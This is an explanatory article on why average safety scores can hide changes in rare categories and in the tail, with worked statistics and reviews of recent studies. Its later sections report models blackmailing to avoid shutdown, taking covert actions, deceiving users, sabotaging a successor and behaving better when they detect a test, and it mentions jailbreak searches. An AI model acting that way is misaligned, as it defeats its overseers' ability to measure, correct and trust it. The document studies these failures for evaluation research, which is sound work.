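# Measuring where a safety intervention changes model behavior, beyond the average score

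## How an average safety score can stay still while behavior changes

A safety evaluation of a language model measures how often the model gives harmful responses, or how harmful those responses are. Developers run one before and after an *intervention*, meaning any deliberate change to a model or its deployment whose effect on safety they want to measure. Examples include extra training, a filter on incoming requests, and a new system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message). Developers then usually compare the average scores from the two runs. Zhou (2026) points out in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* that almost every benchmark of language-model safety or quality reports a mean.

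Means are appealing largely because they are easy to compute and stabilize quickly as a test grows, but many different patterns of behavior can produce the same mean. A model can get slightly better at common requests and much worse at a rare kind while its average score stays the same.

### How evaluators make a safety score

An evaluator collects prompts, has the model answer each prompt at least once, has a judge score the answers for harm, and averages the scores. The judge may be a person, a classifier or another language model. In June 2026 Anthropic published such an average for Claude Mythos 5 in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. The prompts covered 16 policy areas in seven languages, and on 97.09% of them (plus or minus 0.20 points) the response did not facilitate the requested harm.

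*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) sets out two common formulas. One is the average judge score. The other is the share of responses that the judge calls harmful, which comes to

$$\text{harmful-response rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

where N is the number of prompts and p_i is the *per-prompt failure probability*, the chance that one response to prompt i is harmful. It is a probability because a model normally picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request on one try and grant it on the next. Estimating it takes many responses to the same prompt. The experiments in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* skipped that step and used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the likeliest next token. Each prompt then yields a single response, and every p_i comes out as 0 or 1.

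Repeated sampling is useful because the average of the p_i hides how they are spread. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, working as a coding agent, 61 malicious requests ten times each, and the model refused 90.25% of the time, or all but roughly 60 of 610 tries. The rate would be about the same if the model complied with six requests every time or with sixty requests once in ten tries each. Somebody could find and fix six consistent failures, but in the second case almost anyone willing to repeat a request could get the model to comply.

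The judge matters as much as the prompts. *What Counts as Attack Success* (2026) compares eight automatic evaluators with human labels on responses from two Meta models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, under an attack called GCG, which appends a machine-optimized string to a harmful request. By the human labels, the two models were about equally vulnerable, with attack success rates of 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. The classifier that comes with HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, gave 4.4% and 1.9%, while OpenAI's moderation tool reversed that ranking, with 3.5% and 7.7%. Only the moderation tool's gap remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The errors also clustered by topic, so a judge can be roughly right on average but badly wrong about one category. Of the 16 successful attacks on Llama-3 that the HarmBench classifier missed, 14 were misinformation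 requests. The moderation tool flagged dozens of refusals, mostly to requests for help with bombs or other weapons.

### Outcomes, quantiles and tails

An *outcome* is the number that the judge gives a response or that the evaluator computes for a prompt. Higher means more harmful here, although in many published scores, including Anthropic's, higher means safer. The *distribution* of outcomes is how many fall at each value. A *quantile* is the value below which a stated share of outcomes lies. For example, the worst 1% of outcomes lie above the 99th percentile. The *tail* is the worst small share of outcomes, a term that is vague unless the share is stated.

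In Zhou's pilot experiment, a classifier called Detoxify scored 2,000 completions from a small Qwen model for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean score was 0.0027, and the mean over the most toxic tenth was 0.0206, so that tenth contributed about three quarters of the overall mean. A mean like this will rise if the most toxic completions get worse, unless an improvement elsewhere cancels the rise.

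Quantiles provide much less information when outcomes are yes-or-no. If 4% of responses are harmful and scored 1, with the rest scored 0, the 95th percentile is 0 and the 99th is 1. The 95th changes only if the failure rate rises above 5%, and the 99th only if it falls below 1%. Comparing two distributions quantile by quantile therefore requires graded outcomes or per-prompt failure probabilities. Economists make such comparisons, which they call quantile treatment effects, but their use in alignment work is still only a proposal.

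### Why a small category can hardly move the average

Suppose an evaluator sorts the prompts into categories and uses the same prompts before and after the intervention. Write w_c for the share of prompts in category c and r_c for the failure rate there. The overall failure rate is the sum of w_c × r_c over the categories. The shares stay fixed, so only the rates can change:

$$\text{change in the mean} = \sum_c w_c \times (\text{change in } r_c)$$

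A category that holds 1% of the prompts has w_c = 0.01. Even if its failure rate rose from zero to 100%, the average failure rate would rise by only one percentage point. A 20-point rise within the category adds 0.2 points to the average. If the failure rate on the other 99% of prompts falls by about 0.2 points, the average stays the same.

Example A puts numbers on this. It is an invented test of 10,000 prompts with one response each.

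| Category | Prompts | Harmful before | Harmful after | Change in rate (points) | Effect on average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General misuse | 6,000 | 240 | 225 | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Privacy | 2,500 | 100 | 95 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| Medical | 1,400 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-harm | 100 | 1 | 21 | +20 | +0.20 |
| All | 10,000 | 411 | 411 | 0 | 0 |

The average score is 4.11% in both runs, even though the model mishandles one in a hundred self-harm prompts in the first run and one in five in the second. Every outcome is a zero or a one, and each run has 411 ones, so the two pooled distributions are identical and no summary of them can show the change. Detecting it requires looking at the categories or at individual prompts.

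The average can hide a change even when shifts in different categories don't cancel exactly. If the misuse and privacy figures had stayed the same, the 20 extra self-harm failures would have raised the average from 4.11% to 4.31%. With 10,000 independent prompts and a failure rate near 4%, each average has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. An evaluator who saw only the two averages would reasonably attribute the difference to noise.

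Anthropic's figures offer a loose real-world parallel. Between Claude Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, the overall harmless rate on single prompts improved from 95.86% to 97.09%. In a separate test, another model played a user through a long conversation about suicide or self-harm, and the share of conversations that the model handled appropriately throughout fell from 70% to 54%. The parallel is loose because those conversations were never part of the overall rate, so gains elsewhere in the average weren't hiding the fall. On single self-harm prompts, the harmless rate held steady at over 99%. The fall could also be chance, since the two scores have margins of error of 13 and 14 points, which combine to about 19 points on a difference of 16. It is harder to dismiss because Anthropic's policy experts also read transcripts and found Mythos 5 suggesting substitutes for self-harm more often than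 before, advice that clinicians dispute. According to Anthropic, the follow-up model, Mythos 5.1, scored 60% on this test in September, a change that is again within the margins of error.

### The reverse case

The same arithmetic can make an intervention look better than it is. In a second example with the same 10,000 prompts, self-harm starts at 20 failures, so the total is 430 and the average is 4.3%. General misuse then falls from 240 failures to 90 and privacy from 100 to 40. The total drops to 220 and the average to 2.2%, even though medical stays at 70 and self-harm at 20.

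A developer could truthfully announce that harmful responses had fallen by almost half, even though one self-harm prompt in five would still get a harmful answer, as before. The reduction of 210 harmful responses is real and worthwhile, but it was all on other kinds of prompts, so a reader would be wrong to conclude that the model had become safer for the most vulnerable users.

### When the mean is the right measure

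The mean remains the right statistic to use under two conditions. First, the score must measure harm on the same scale for every topic, so that an outcome of 2 is always twice as bad as an outcome of 1. Second, each kind of request must appear in the test about as often as users send it. The mean outcome multiplied by the number of requests then gives the total harm to expect from deployment, so an intervention that lowers the mean lowers the total, even if one category gets worse. People may still object to that trade because they care who bears the harm, or because they will not accept certain harms whatever the benefit elsewhere.

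Example A meets the first condition only if a self-harm failure does exactly as much damage as a privacy or misuse failure. If it does ten times as much, the weighted total rises from 420 to 600, an increase of 43%. Any weight above one for self-harm failures makes the score rise instead of staying flat. The unweighted average gives every failure a weight of one, and probably nobody chose that weight on purpose.

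Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that when losses have a long tail, mean performance does not summarize the quantity of interest at all. That seems too strong, because a mean in true units of harm would count a catastrophe at its full size. Such a mean is hard to estimate in practice, since a test of 10,000 prompts will almost never contain an event that happens once in a million requests, and nobody has an agreed number for how bad the event would be. Navaie also says that the 0.1% of cases that failed are more informative than the 99.9% score, which is good advice for anyone deciding what to fix.

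### Refusal rates and judge scores

A refusal rate gives every refusal the same weight, so declining to write a fake product review counts as much as declining to help build a bomb. Averaging across benchmarks makes the score even harder to interpret. *SafeTune* (2026) measures the damage that fine-tuning does to safety with a refusal rate averaged over seven benchmarks, and 15 of 16 fine-tuned models scored below the models they started from. That average is useful as a warning, but it doesn't show which refusals were lost. The aggregate in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) averages nine benchmarks that cover, among other things, refusal of harmful requests, needless refusal of harmless ones, social stereotyping and hazardous knowledge. A nine-point gain on the stereotyping test would offset a nine-point loss in resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safety training),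 leaving the aggregate unchanged.

Counting each response as simply safe or unsafe also ignores how severe the failures are. OpenAI's safe-completion training teaches a model to give whatever help it safely can, whereas older training pushed it to either comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) found that this training moved responses from more severe categories of harm to less severe ones. A failure rate that counts every unsafe response equally would not show this shift.

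When judges rate harm from 1 to 5, their ratings put responses in order of severity, but the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. An average treats these steps as equal. If forty responses improve from 2 (slightly off) to 1 (harmless) and ten others worsen from 1 to 5 (detailed help with something dangerous), the average does not change. The human ratings in the safe-completion study have the same weakness. Reviewers scored responses from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe), so a slip from "safe" to "borderline safe" lowers the average as much as one from "borderline unsafe" to "unsafe". *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) avoids assuming equal steps by comparing the odds of a more severe rating. The odds for Mistral's Pixtral Large were 9.6 times those for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the odds for GPT-5 were 1.3 times those for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each ratio still summarizes a whole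 distribution in one number, so a change confined to the top rating can go unnoticed.

In Anthropic's multi-turn tests, each risk area has its own grading rubric. The system card warns against comparing scores across areas because some rubrics are harder than others. Averaging the scores would therefore combine numbers that don't yet share a common unit.

### Test prompts and real use

The second condition fails mostly because evaluators deliberately choose hard prompts. Modern models pass the easy ones, so a test built from those would no longer distinguish between models. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* bases its comparison on challenging requests from production and on attacks by human testers. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, OpenAI says that it built its tests around cases where existing models were doing badly and that the error rates do not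 represent average traffic.

The people who assemble such a test set each category's weight by choosing which requests to include. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) sorts HarmBench requests by type of harm and finds 103 under harm and misuse and one under privacy and property. A finer sorting puts 11 under mental harm. These counts don't measure how often people in distress write to a chatbot, but they determine how far a change in each category can move the score.

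A model can behave better or worse in use than it does in tests. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of ChatGPT's messages that violated policy tripled with the August update, from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI called the regression statistically significant, but it saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the new model on live users, and it promised to investigate the discrepancy. Tests can also differ from use in how the model is deployed, not only in the prompts. Claude Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, handled 58% of Anthropic's self-harm conversations appropriately with no system prompt, and 96% with the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer app. Which figure applies depends on how a user reaches the model, so a change in the mix of users would move an average over both even if the model's behavior in each setting stayed the same.

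## What studies found when they looked beneath the average

Example A is invented, but several studies from 2025 and 2026 report enough detail to check whether real changes resemble it. The researchers mostly had other goals, such as developing a better training method or a way to find jailbreaks, and some of the most useful figures are in appendices.

None of the studies computed a quantile treatment effect, which compares outcomes ranked by how bad they are. Most broke the score down by topic instead. Topic averages don't isolate the worst 1% of outcomes, which may be spread across every topic. If the average for cyberattack requests gets worse, all the answers may have become slightly worse, or a few may have become disastrous.

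### Uneven shifts after fine-tuning

The largest sample comes from Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned models (finished models given extra training) from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Of these, 121 started from Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and 92 from Google's Gemma 3 12B. Judging by their names, the models were trained for purposes ranging from answering medical questions to talking like a pirate, and a few were trained for safety.

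Each model answered 1,523 harmful requests from four public test sets, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored every answer from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The researchers sorted the requests into 13 categories and, for each one, subtracted the original model's average score from the fine-tuned model's.

In many categories, fine-tuning shifted models toward more harmful answers on average. For Qwen, the larger rises were in disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud. On copyright, the average shift was toward less harmful answers for both Qwen and Gemma. The size of the shift within a category, and sometimes its direction, depended on which of the two families the starting model came from. Individual models varied even more. In many categories the standard deviation of the shifts was larger than their mean, so the average is a poor guide to how fine-tuning changed any particular model.

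Many of the shifts were small. The researchers labeled a category "largely unchanged" if its average moved by less than 0.08 on the five-point scale. Their main project was to train models to report these labels about themselves, and their baseline was to always guess the most common label. That guess was right for 44% to 65% of the combinations of model and category, depending on the test split. It did equally well whether or not the label had to include the size of the shift, which suggests that the most common label was "largely unchanged" and that roughly half of the combinations showed little or no movement.

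Some of the movement in the smallest categories is probably noise. The categories ranged from 327 prompts on violence and weapons down to 20 on political persuasion. With 20 prompts, one answer going from 1 to 3 raises the average by 0.1, enough to count as "slightly riskier". The violence category would need a net rise of 27 points across its answers to get the same label. The 213 models also aren't fully independent, since 17 of the Qwen models appear to be snapshots from three training runs.

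A category can also contain changes in both directions. GPT-5.6 Luna compared one fine-tuned model's answers about cyberattacks with the original model's. It described clearer refusals of step-by-step exploitation, but also help with ransom messages that was sometimes more persuasive. These changes could easily cancel out in the category's average.

The choice of test set can reverse the conclusion. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports results for models made by fine-tuning Llama-8B on GSM8k, a collection of school math problems. These models gave harmful answers much less often than the original model on one public test, SORRY-Bench, and more often on another, BeaverTails-Intent. Pooling the two tests would show a rise or a fall depending on how many prompts came from each.

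### Four generations of Gemma

Developers and users also want to know whether a new generation of a model is safer than the last. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, ran an automated search for jailbreaks against four generations of Google's Gemma, three times per model with different random seeds. An attack counted as successful if a small Llama model classified the response as harmful and not a refusal. The table gives success rates in percent, with standard deviations across seeds, overall and for five of the seven categories.

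| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 21.3 ± 3.7 | 19.0 ± 10.6 | 33.7 ± 1.3 | 12.3 ± 4.2 |
| Cybercrime | 70.4 ± 4.2 | 47.2 ± 34.8 | 83.3 ± 8.3 | 1.9 ± 3.2 |
| Misinformation | 7.4 ± 4.2 | 16.7 ± 2.8 | 79.6 ± 5.8 | 52.8 ± 30.9 |
| Copyright | 20.4 ± 6.4 | 34.3 ± 18.5 | 15.7 ± 4.2 | 25.0 ± 38.5 |
| Chemical and biological | 13.0 ± 3.2 | 7.4 ± 8.5 | 15.7 ± 15.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
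| Harassment | 5.6 ± 5.6 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 2.8 ± 0.0 | 1.9 ± 1.6 |

The overall rate barely changed from Gemma 1 to Gemma 2, jumped with Gemma 3 and fell to its lowest with Gemma 4. The cybercrime rate followed roughly the same pattern, with larger changes. The harassment rate stayed near zero throughout, and the copyright rate was lowest in Gemma 3, the most vulnerable generation overall.

The most striking contrast is between the first and last generations, where the overall rate fell by nine points while the misinformation rate rose about sevenfold, from 7.4% to 52.8%. An evaluator who saw only the overall rates would call Gemma 4 the safer model, which is right for cybercrime and for chemical and biological threats but wrong for misinformation.

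Some rates varied widely between runs. Gemma 4's copyright rates in the three runs were 2.8%, 69.4% and 2.8%, so the average of 25% doesn't describe any of them. Each run's rate for a category is based on at most 36 attacks. Even so, every Gemma 4 run must have had a higher misinformation rate than every Gemma 1 run, because three numbers with a mean of 52.8 and a standard deviation of 30.9 can't include one below about 17, and Gemma 1's three can't include one above about 12. But the rise in misinformation was singled out after the fact because it stood out most among seven categories, and results chosen that way tend to look stronger than they are.

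Gemma 3's overall rates were also higher in every run (32.9% to 35.2%) than in any run of Gemma 2 (9.7% to 30.6%) or Gemma 4 (7.5% to 14.8%). Mitra nevertheless does not claim that the differences are statistically significant. A permutation test measures how often randomly reassigning the runs to two models would separate them as sharply. With three runs per model, there are only 20 ways to divide the runs, and two of those separate the models completely, so the p-value can't go below 0.10.

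The judge, a small Llama model, is another weak point. A larger Llama model reviewed 46 responses that the judge had classified as harmful and agreed on 34, including six of nine on misinformation and five of ten on copyright. The results also depended on what Mitra counted. An earlier version of the paper counted every non-refusal as a successful attack and reported a 100% success rate on copyright for all four generations, but the judge had not classified most of those responses as harmful.

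The search tailored its attacks to each model, so the models were not compared on the same prompts. When Mitra replayed attacks from one generation on the others, the success rates dropped to between 1.4% and 7.9%. Attacks found on other generations succeeded against Gemma 3 at most 6.7% of the time, compared with a third of the time for attacks tailored to it. A developer who retested a new model only on old attacks could therefore miss such a regression. The design also doesn't isolate the cause of the changes, because the four models differ in size, architecture and presumably training data.

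### A large fall with failures left over

A score can also fall steeply while the worst behavior persists. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published an experiment on *scheming*, which means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. They measured a simpler stand-in, *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task.

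The intervention was extra training that taught two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about written rules against deception before acting. The training covered only a narrow set of situations with an incentive to break rules in secret. The test was much broader, with 26 evaluations and more than 180 simulated environments that other researchers had built separately. These included chances to commit sabotage or deliberately do badly on a test.

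OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini in situations unlike those used for training. These roughly thirtyfold reductions would be hard to dismiss as noise.

Some of the covert actions that remained after training were serious. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes models that took covert actions without considering the rules, and others that reasoned about the rules and went ahead anyway. In a few very rare cases, a model made up new principles or grossly misrepresented the real ones. If the training mostly removed mild deceptions, total harm fell by less than the rate of covert actions, which dropped thirtyfold.

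Two further experiments tested whether the improvement held up. In one, the researchers trained o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, then gave it the anti-scheming training. This suppressed most of the sabotage, but further probing still found some. In the other, they gave the improved o4-mini more training in ordinary skills such as coding, and covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%. That is still far below the original 8.7%, but the developer would have missed the increase if testing had stopped before the extra training.

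The relative improvement was smaller on conversations resembling real ChatGPT use. OpenAI has an internal test of whether a model deceives users in such conversations, for example by claiming to have improved their code when it hasn't. The anti-scheming training cut deception on this test by slightly more than half, from 31.4% to 14.2%. That drop of 17.2 percentage points is larger than o3's 12.6-point drop on the scheming tests, but it leaves deception in about one conversation in seven. OpenAI warns that the two rates aren't directly comparable because it measured them differently, and says it doesn't fully understand why the reduction wasn't larger.

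### Whether the model recognized the test

One possible reason is *evaluation awareness*, in which a model behaves well because it recognizes that it is being tested. Its score then improves without the model being any safer in use. This could explain any improvement in a safety score, and it is a particular problem for research on deception, since training against scheming could instead teach a model to hide it.

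Apollo Research counted how often the models explicitly mentioned being evaluated in their written reasoning. After the anti-scheming training, the share of samples with such remarks rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. The researchers then edited o3's reasoning to test whether the remarks affected its behavior. o3 took covert actions more often when they removed the remarks and less often when they added some, so awareness of being evaluated does lower the rate of covert actions.

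Spoken awareness can't account for most of o3's improvement, however. Its share of aware samples rose by 2.2 percentage points, while covert actions fell by 12.6. Even if every newly aware sample would otherwise have contained a covert action, awareness would explain about a sixth of the fall. By the same calculation, awareness could explain at most 4.6 of the 8.4 points for o4-mini, or just over half. The real contributions are probably much smaller. If the newly aware samples would otherwise have contained covert actions at the typical rate, awareness would explain less than half a point for either model. Apollo Research also found that models often guessed the purpose of a test wrongly, and sometimes misbehaved after guessing it correctly.

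This calculation covers only awareness that a model puts into words. Unspoken awareness could in principle explain any amount of the fall, and nobody can count it by reading the model's reasoning. Filtering out transcripts that mention a test therefore only partly controls for awareness. Anthropic used this filter when it selected the main case studies for a 2026 audit, and cautioned that it was far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness.

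The improvement may have been smaller on ChatGPT conversations because models behave better when a situation looks like a test. The training may also have failed to carry over, since the models had practiced not breaking rules in secret, and falsely claiming to have finished a job is a rather different habit. The difference in measurement methods might explain some of the gap too, and the published figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

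Evaluation awareness can also rise without any safety training. Apollo Research compared an early and a late checkpoint from an experimental, capabilities-only OpenAI training run, and the share of samples with explicit remarks about being tested rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. A later model might therefore get a better safety score than an earlier one partly because it is better at noticing tests, even if nobody had tried to make it safer. Evaluators comparing two models need to measure awareness in both, and can't assume it affects both scores equally.

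### Training on cases close to the test

Anthropic found a gap between test results and wider behavior that doesn't necessarily depend on a model's awareness of being tested. In earlier research, models from several developers blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of trials. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would eliminate such behavior. Their main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, and their score was the average rate of misbehavior over three kinds of scenario, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Sonnet 4 finished its initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail research, so that training couldn't have included the published accounts of the test.

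Researchers first trained Claude on scenarios much like those in the test, using about 10,000 transcripts in which it resisted the temptation to misbehave. This reduced its rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the responses also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data.

A developer who ran only that test would have seen misbehavior fall by more than 90%. But training on examples that closely matched the test did not reduce misalignment on automated audits that the team had kept out of training. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

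Training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice produced better results. These conversations look much less like the test, where Claude itself has to choose. Training on 3 million tokens (word fragments) of this material improved the test score as much as a dataset about 28 times as large, and the resulting model did best on an older version of the automated audit. Two interventions with about the same test score therefore had quite different effects elsewhere.

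Released models showed a similar pattern. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only ones that Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmails in the test, but it misbehaves much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. That score is weaker evidence for Haiku 4.5 than for the later models, because Haiku 4.5 was trained on similar scenarios and they weren't.

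Audits like these can show when an improvement is narrow, provided developers keep them out of training. But they are still simulations designed by the developer, and they too can miss rare failures. Anthropic acknowledges that its auditing cannot yet rule out scenarios in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

### When the average and the tail moved together

Not every average is misleading. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) compared two ways of teaching a model to prefer safe responses over unsafe ones. The standard method, direct preference optimization, presents pairs of responses in random order. The alternative moves from easy pairs to hard ones in stages. The researchers removed the built-in safeguards from three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters and trained each model three times with each method. Averaged over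 three public tests, the harmful-response rate was 23.5% with the standard method and 9.9% with the staged one.

The staged method reduced harmful responses by almost the same proportion in topics the training data rarely covered as in other topics. Kumar and colleagues compared categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts with the rest. In the rarely trained categories, the harmful-response rate fell from 29.7% to 7.5%, a drop of 22.2 percentage points, or about 75% of the starting rate. In the others it fell from 16.5% to 4.4%, a drop of 12.1 points, or about 73%.

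The reductions were similar between the two groups but varied much more within them. Harmful responses fell by 88% for illegal activity and for fraud, but by only 46% for privacy violations and 38% for prompts the classifier had labeled "other" or not clearly harmful. This last category made up only 7% of the test prompts in the well-trained group but over half of the harmful responses that remained there under the staged method. It was also rare in the training data. The judge labeled each response only as safe or unsafe, so the results can't show whether the most severe responses declined as much as the mild ones.

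The category figures also don't quite fit the headline result. Weighted by the number of test prompts, they imply an overall rate of 21.6% for the standard method and 5.6% for the staged one. The second figure is lower than the staged method's average on any of the three tests, so the breakdown probably comes from different runs from the headline result. The even improvement across the two groups may well be real. Judge error is a smaller concern. The judge agreed with human labels on 93% of 200 sampled responses, and 13 of its 14 mistakes were harmful responses it had passed as safe.

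Behavior can also deteriorate broadly. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on data that had harmless content but weakened their refusals. They then gave the models the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public test, and had a Gemini model score each answer from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful assistance). Before fine-tuning, almost every answer from Llama-3.2-3B scored 1. Afterward, the scores were spread from 2 to 5, with a substantial share at 5, and the mean was 2.47. A control model fine-tuned on ordinary data had a mean of 1.04.

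This study comes closest to a comparison of quantiles, because it shows how many answers received each score before and after the intervention. Wang and colleagues did not calculate any quantile effects, but the 99th percentile must have ended up at 5. They use the spread of scores to argue that a few outliers weren't responsible for the higher mean, though the mean alone shows this. Scores run from 1 to 5, so a mean of 2.47 requires at least 37% of the answers to score above 1.

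The control's mean of 1.04 is much harder to interpret. Over 520 answers, the total is about 21 points above the minimum, which could mean that 21 answers scored 2 instead of 1 or that five gave explicit help with something harmful.

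## Designing a comparison that can detect a shift in the tail

Several of the category results above rested on a few dozen prompts, or on a score too crude to separate mild failures from severe ones, and later analysis can't fix either problem. To find out whether the worst behavior changed, an evaluator has to choose the outcome, the prompts, the number of responses and the judge for that purpose before running either model.

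Official guidance covers only part of what evaluators need, so methods for comparing tails have to come from general statistics. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released two relevant drafts in 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* is about automated tests in general, and *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* deals with uplift, or how much a system adds to what its users can do. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to calculate how many test items they need and to check automated scores against human judgments. But it focuses mostly on capabilities and leaves out refusal testing and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

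### Choosing an outcome with a visible tail

A yes-or-no label has no informative quantiles, so the evaluator needs a finer measure, such as a severity scale with a written description and examples for each level. The top level matters most. If it covers everything from a phishing email to a working recipe for a nerve agent, answers at that level can get far worse without changing the score.

A classifier's confidence is a poor substitute for severity. Detoxify, the toxicity classifier in Zhou's experiments, gave at least 0.995 out of 1 to a completion in which a football fan swears about his losing team. That score reflects high confidence that the text is toxic, but the text does little harm. Scores also pile up near the maximum. Among the worst 1% of completions from Mistral-Nemo, 14% scored above 0.9. Zhou spread the scores out with a logit transform, log(s/(1 − s)), which fixed a statistical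 problem with fitting a curve to the tail but can't recover differences in severity that the classifier never measured.

Another option is the per-prompt failure probability, which shows how reliably a request produces harm but not how bad the harm is.

The evaluator can also report exceedance rates at several thresholds, such as the shares of responses rated 3 or above, 4 or above, and 5. These rates are easy to explain and don't require equal steps between ratings. But the evaluator has to fix the thresholds in advance. Zhou compared how heavy different models' tails were, using five cutoffs between the 95th and 99th percentiles. One pair of models appeared to differ only at the 97th percentile. That difference was almost certainly noise, but an evaluator who had checked only that cutoff could have published it as a finding.

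### How many responses to draw from each prompt

Estimated failure probabilities spread out more than the true ones, and the extra spread looks like a tail. Suppose every prompt in a test has a true failure probability of 5%, and the evaluator draws ten responses from each. The chance that a given prompt fails at least three times is

$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{10}{k}(0.05)^k(0.95)^{10-k} \approx 0.0115$$

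If every prompt has a true failure rate of 5% and an evaluator draws ten responses to each, 11 or 12 prompts in a test of 1,000 will seem to fail at least 30% of the time. The 99th percentile of the estimated failure rates will be about 30%, although no prompt is worse than any other. That percentile falls to 11% with 100 draws per prompt and to about 7% with 1,000. An evaluator who drew ten responses per prompt before an intervention and 100 after it would therefore see the tail shrink by almost two thirds with no change in the model. The same noise also makes some individual prompts appear to switch between passing and failing when the model's behavior hasn't changed.

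More draws per prompt usually mean fewer prompts. A budget of 10,000 responses gives the most precise estimate of an average when each response is to a different prompt. For finding prompts that fail often, it may be better to draw ten responses to each of 1,000 prompts, then run a second round on every prompt that looked bad under either model. Estimates for those prompts should use only the second-round draws. Their first-round failure rates are too high on average, because some of the prompts were selected partly by chance.

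### Oversampling rare categories

A test that copies real traffic will contain few prompts from rare categories. Including more of them fixes this, as long as the overall score still counts each category by its share of real traffic. To do that, each prompt is weighted by its category's share of real traffic divided by that category's share of the test.

Example A had 100 self-harm prompts out of 10,000. If the evaluator had used 2,000 self-harm prompts and 8,000 others, the intervention would have raised the unweighted average from about 3.5% to 7.4%. That increase is misleading because self-harm prompts would make up 20% of the test instead of 1%. Weighting each self-harm prompt by 0.05 and each other prompt by about 1.24 returns the averages with and without the intervention to 4.11%.

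Oversampling the self-harm category reduces the standard error on the change in its rate from 4.2 percentage points to 0.9, while the standard error of the overall average rises only from about 0.20 to 0.22 points. Quantiles of the whole distribution need the same weights as the overall average, or the "worst 1%" will be the worst 1% of the oversampled mix.

Evaluators, especially those outside the company that runs the model, may not know each category's real share. They can still report each category's own rate, which needs no weights. The extra prompts also have to be distinct requests, because two thousand rewordings of 50 requests provide little information about the category as a whole.

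### How many prompts a category needs

*Power* is the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. For two failure rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of prompts per model is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where the z terms come from the normal distribution. With a 5% significance level and 80% power they add up to 2.80. Telling 1% from 3% then takes about 770 prompts per model, in that category alone. The last column of the table uses a stricter level of 0.25%, which is 5% divided among 20 categories.

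| True rates to tell apart | Prompts per model, one test | Prompts per model and category, 20 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 430 | 820 |
| 1% and 3% | 770 | 1,460 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 4,400 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 44,700 |

These figures assume one response per prompt, a perfect judge and separate prompts for the two models. Using the same prompts for both usually reduces the number of prompts needed. Very large changes also need far fewer prompts, and Example A's jump from 1% to 21% would be clear with 100. Ordinary sampling becomes impractical at rates far below one in a thousand.

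Small samples can also show large effects that aren't real. In Zhou's pilot, adding noise to a model's input seemed to make the tail of its toxicity scores much heavier, raising an index of heaviness by 0.28. The pilot used 2,000 prompts per condition, which left only 100 completions above the 95th percentile. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. The pilot had passed a standard check of how well the fitted curve matched the data, so the only protection was a minimum sample size chosen beforehand.

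### Keeping the rest of the test the same

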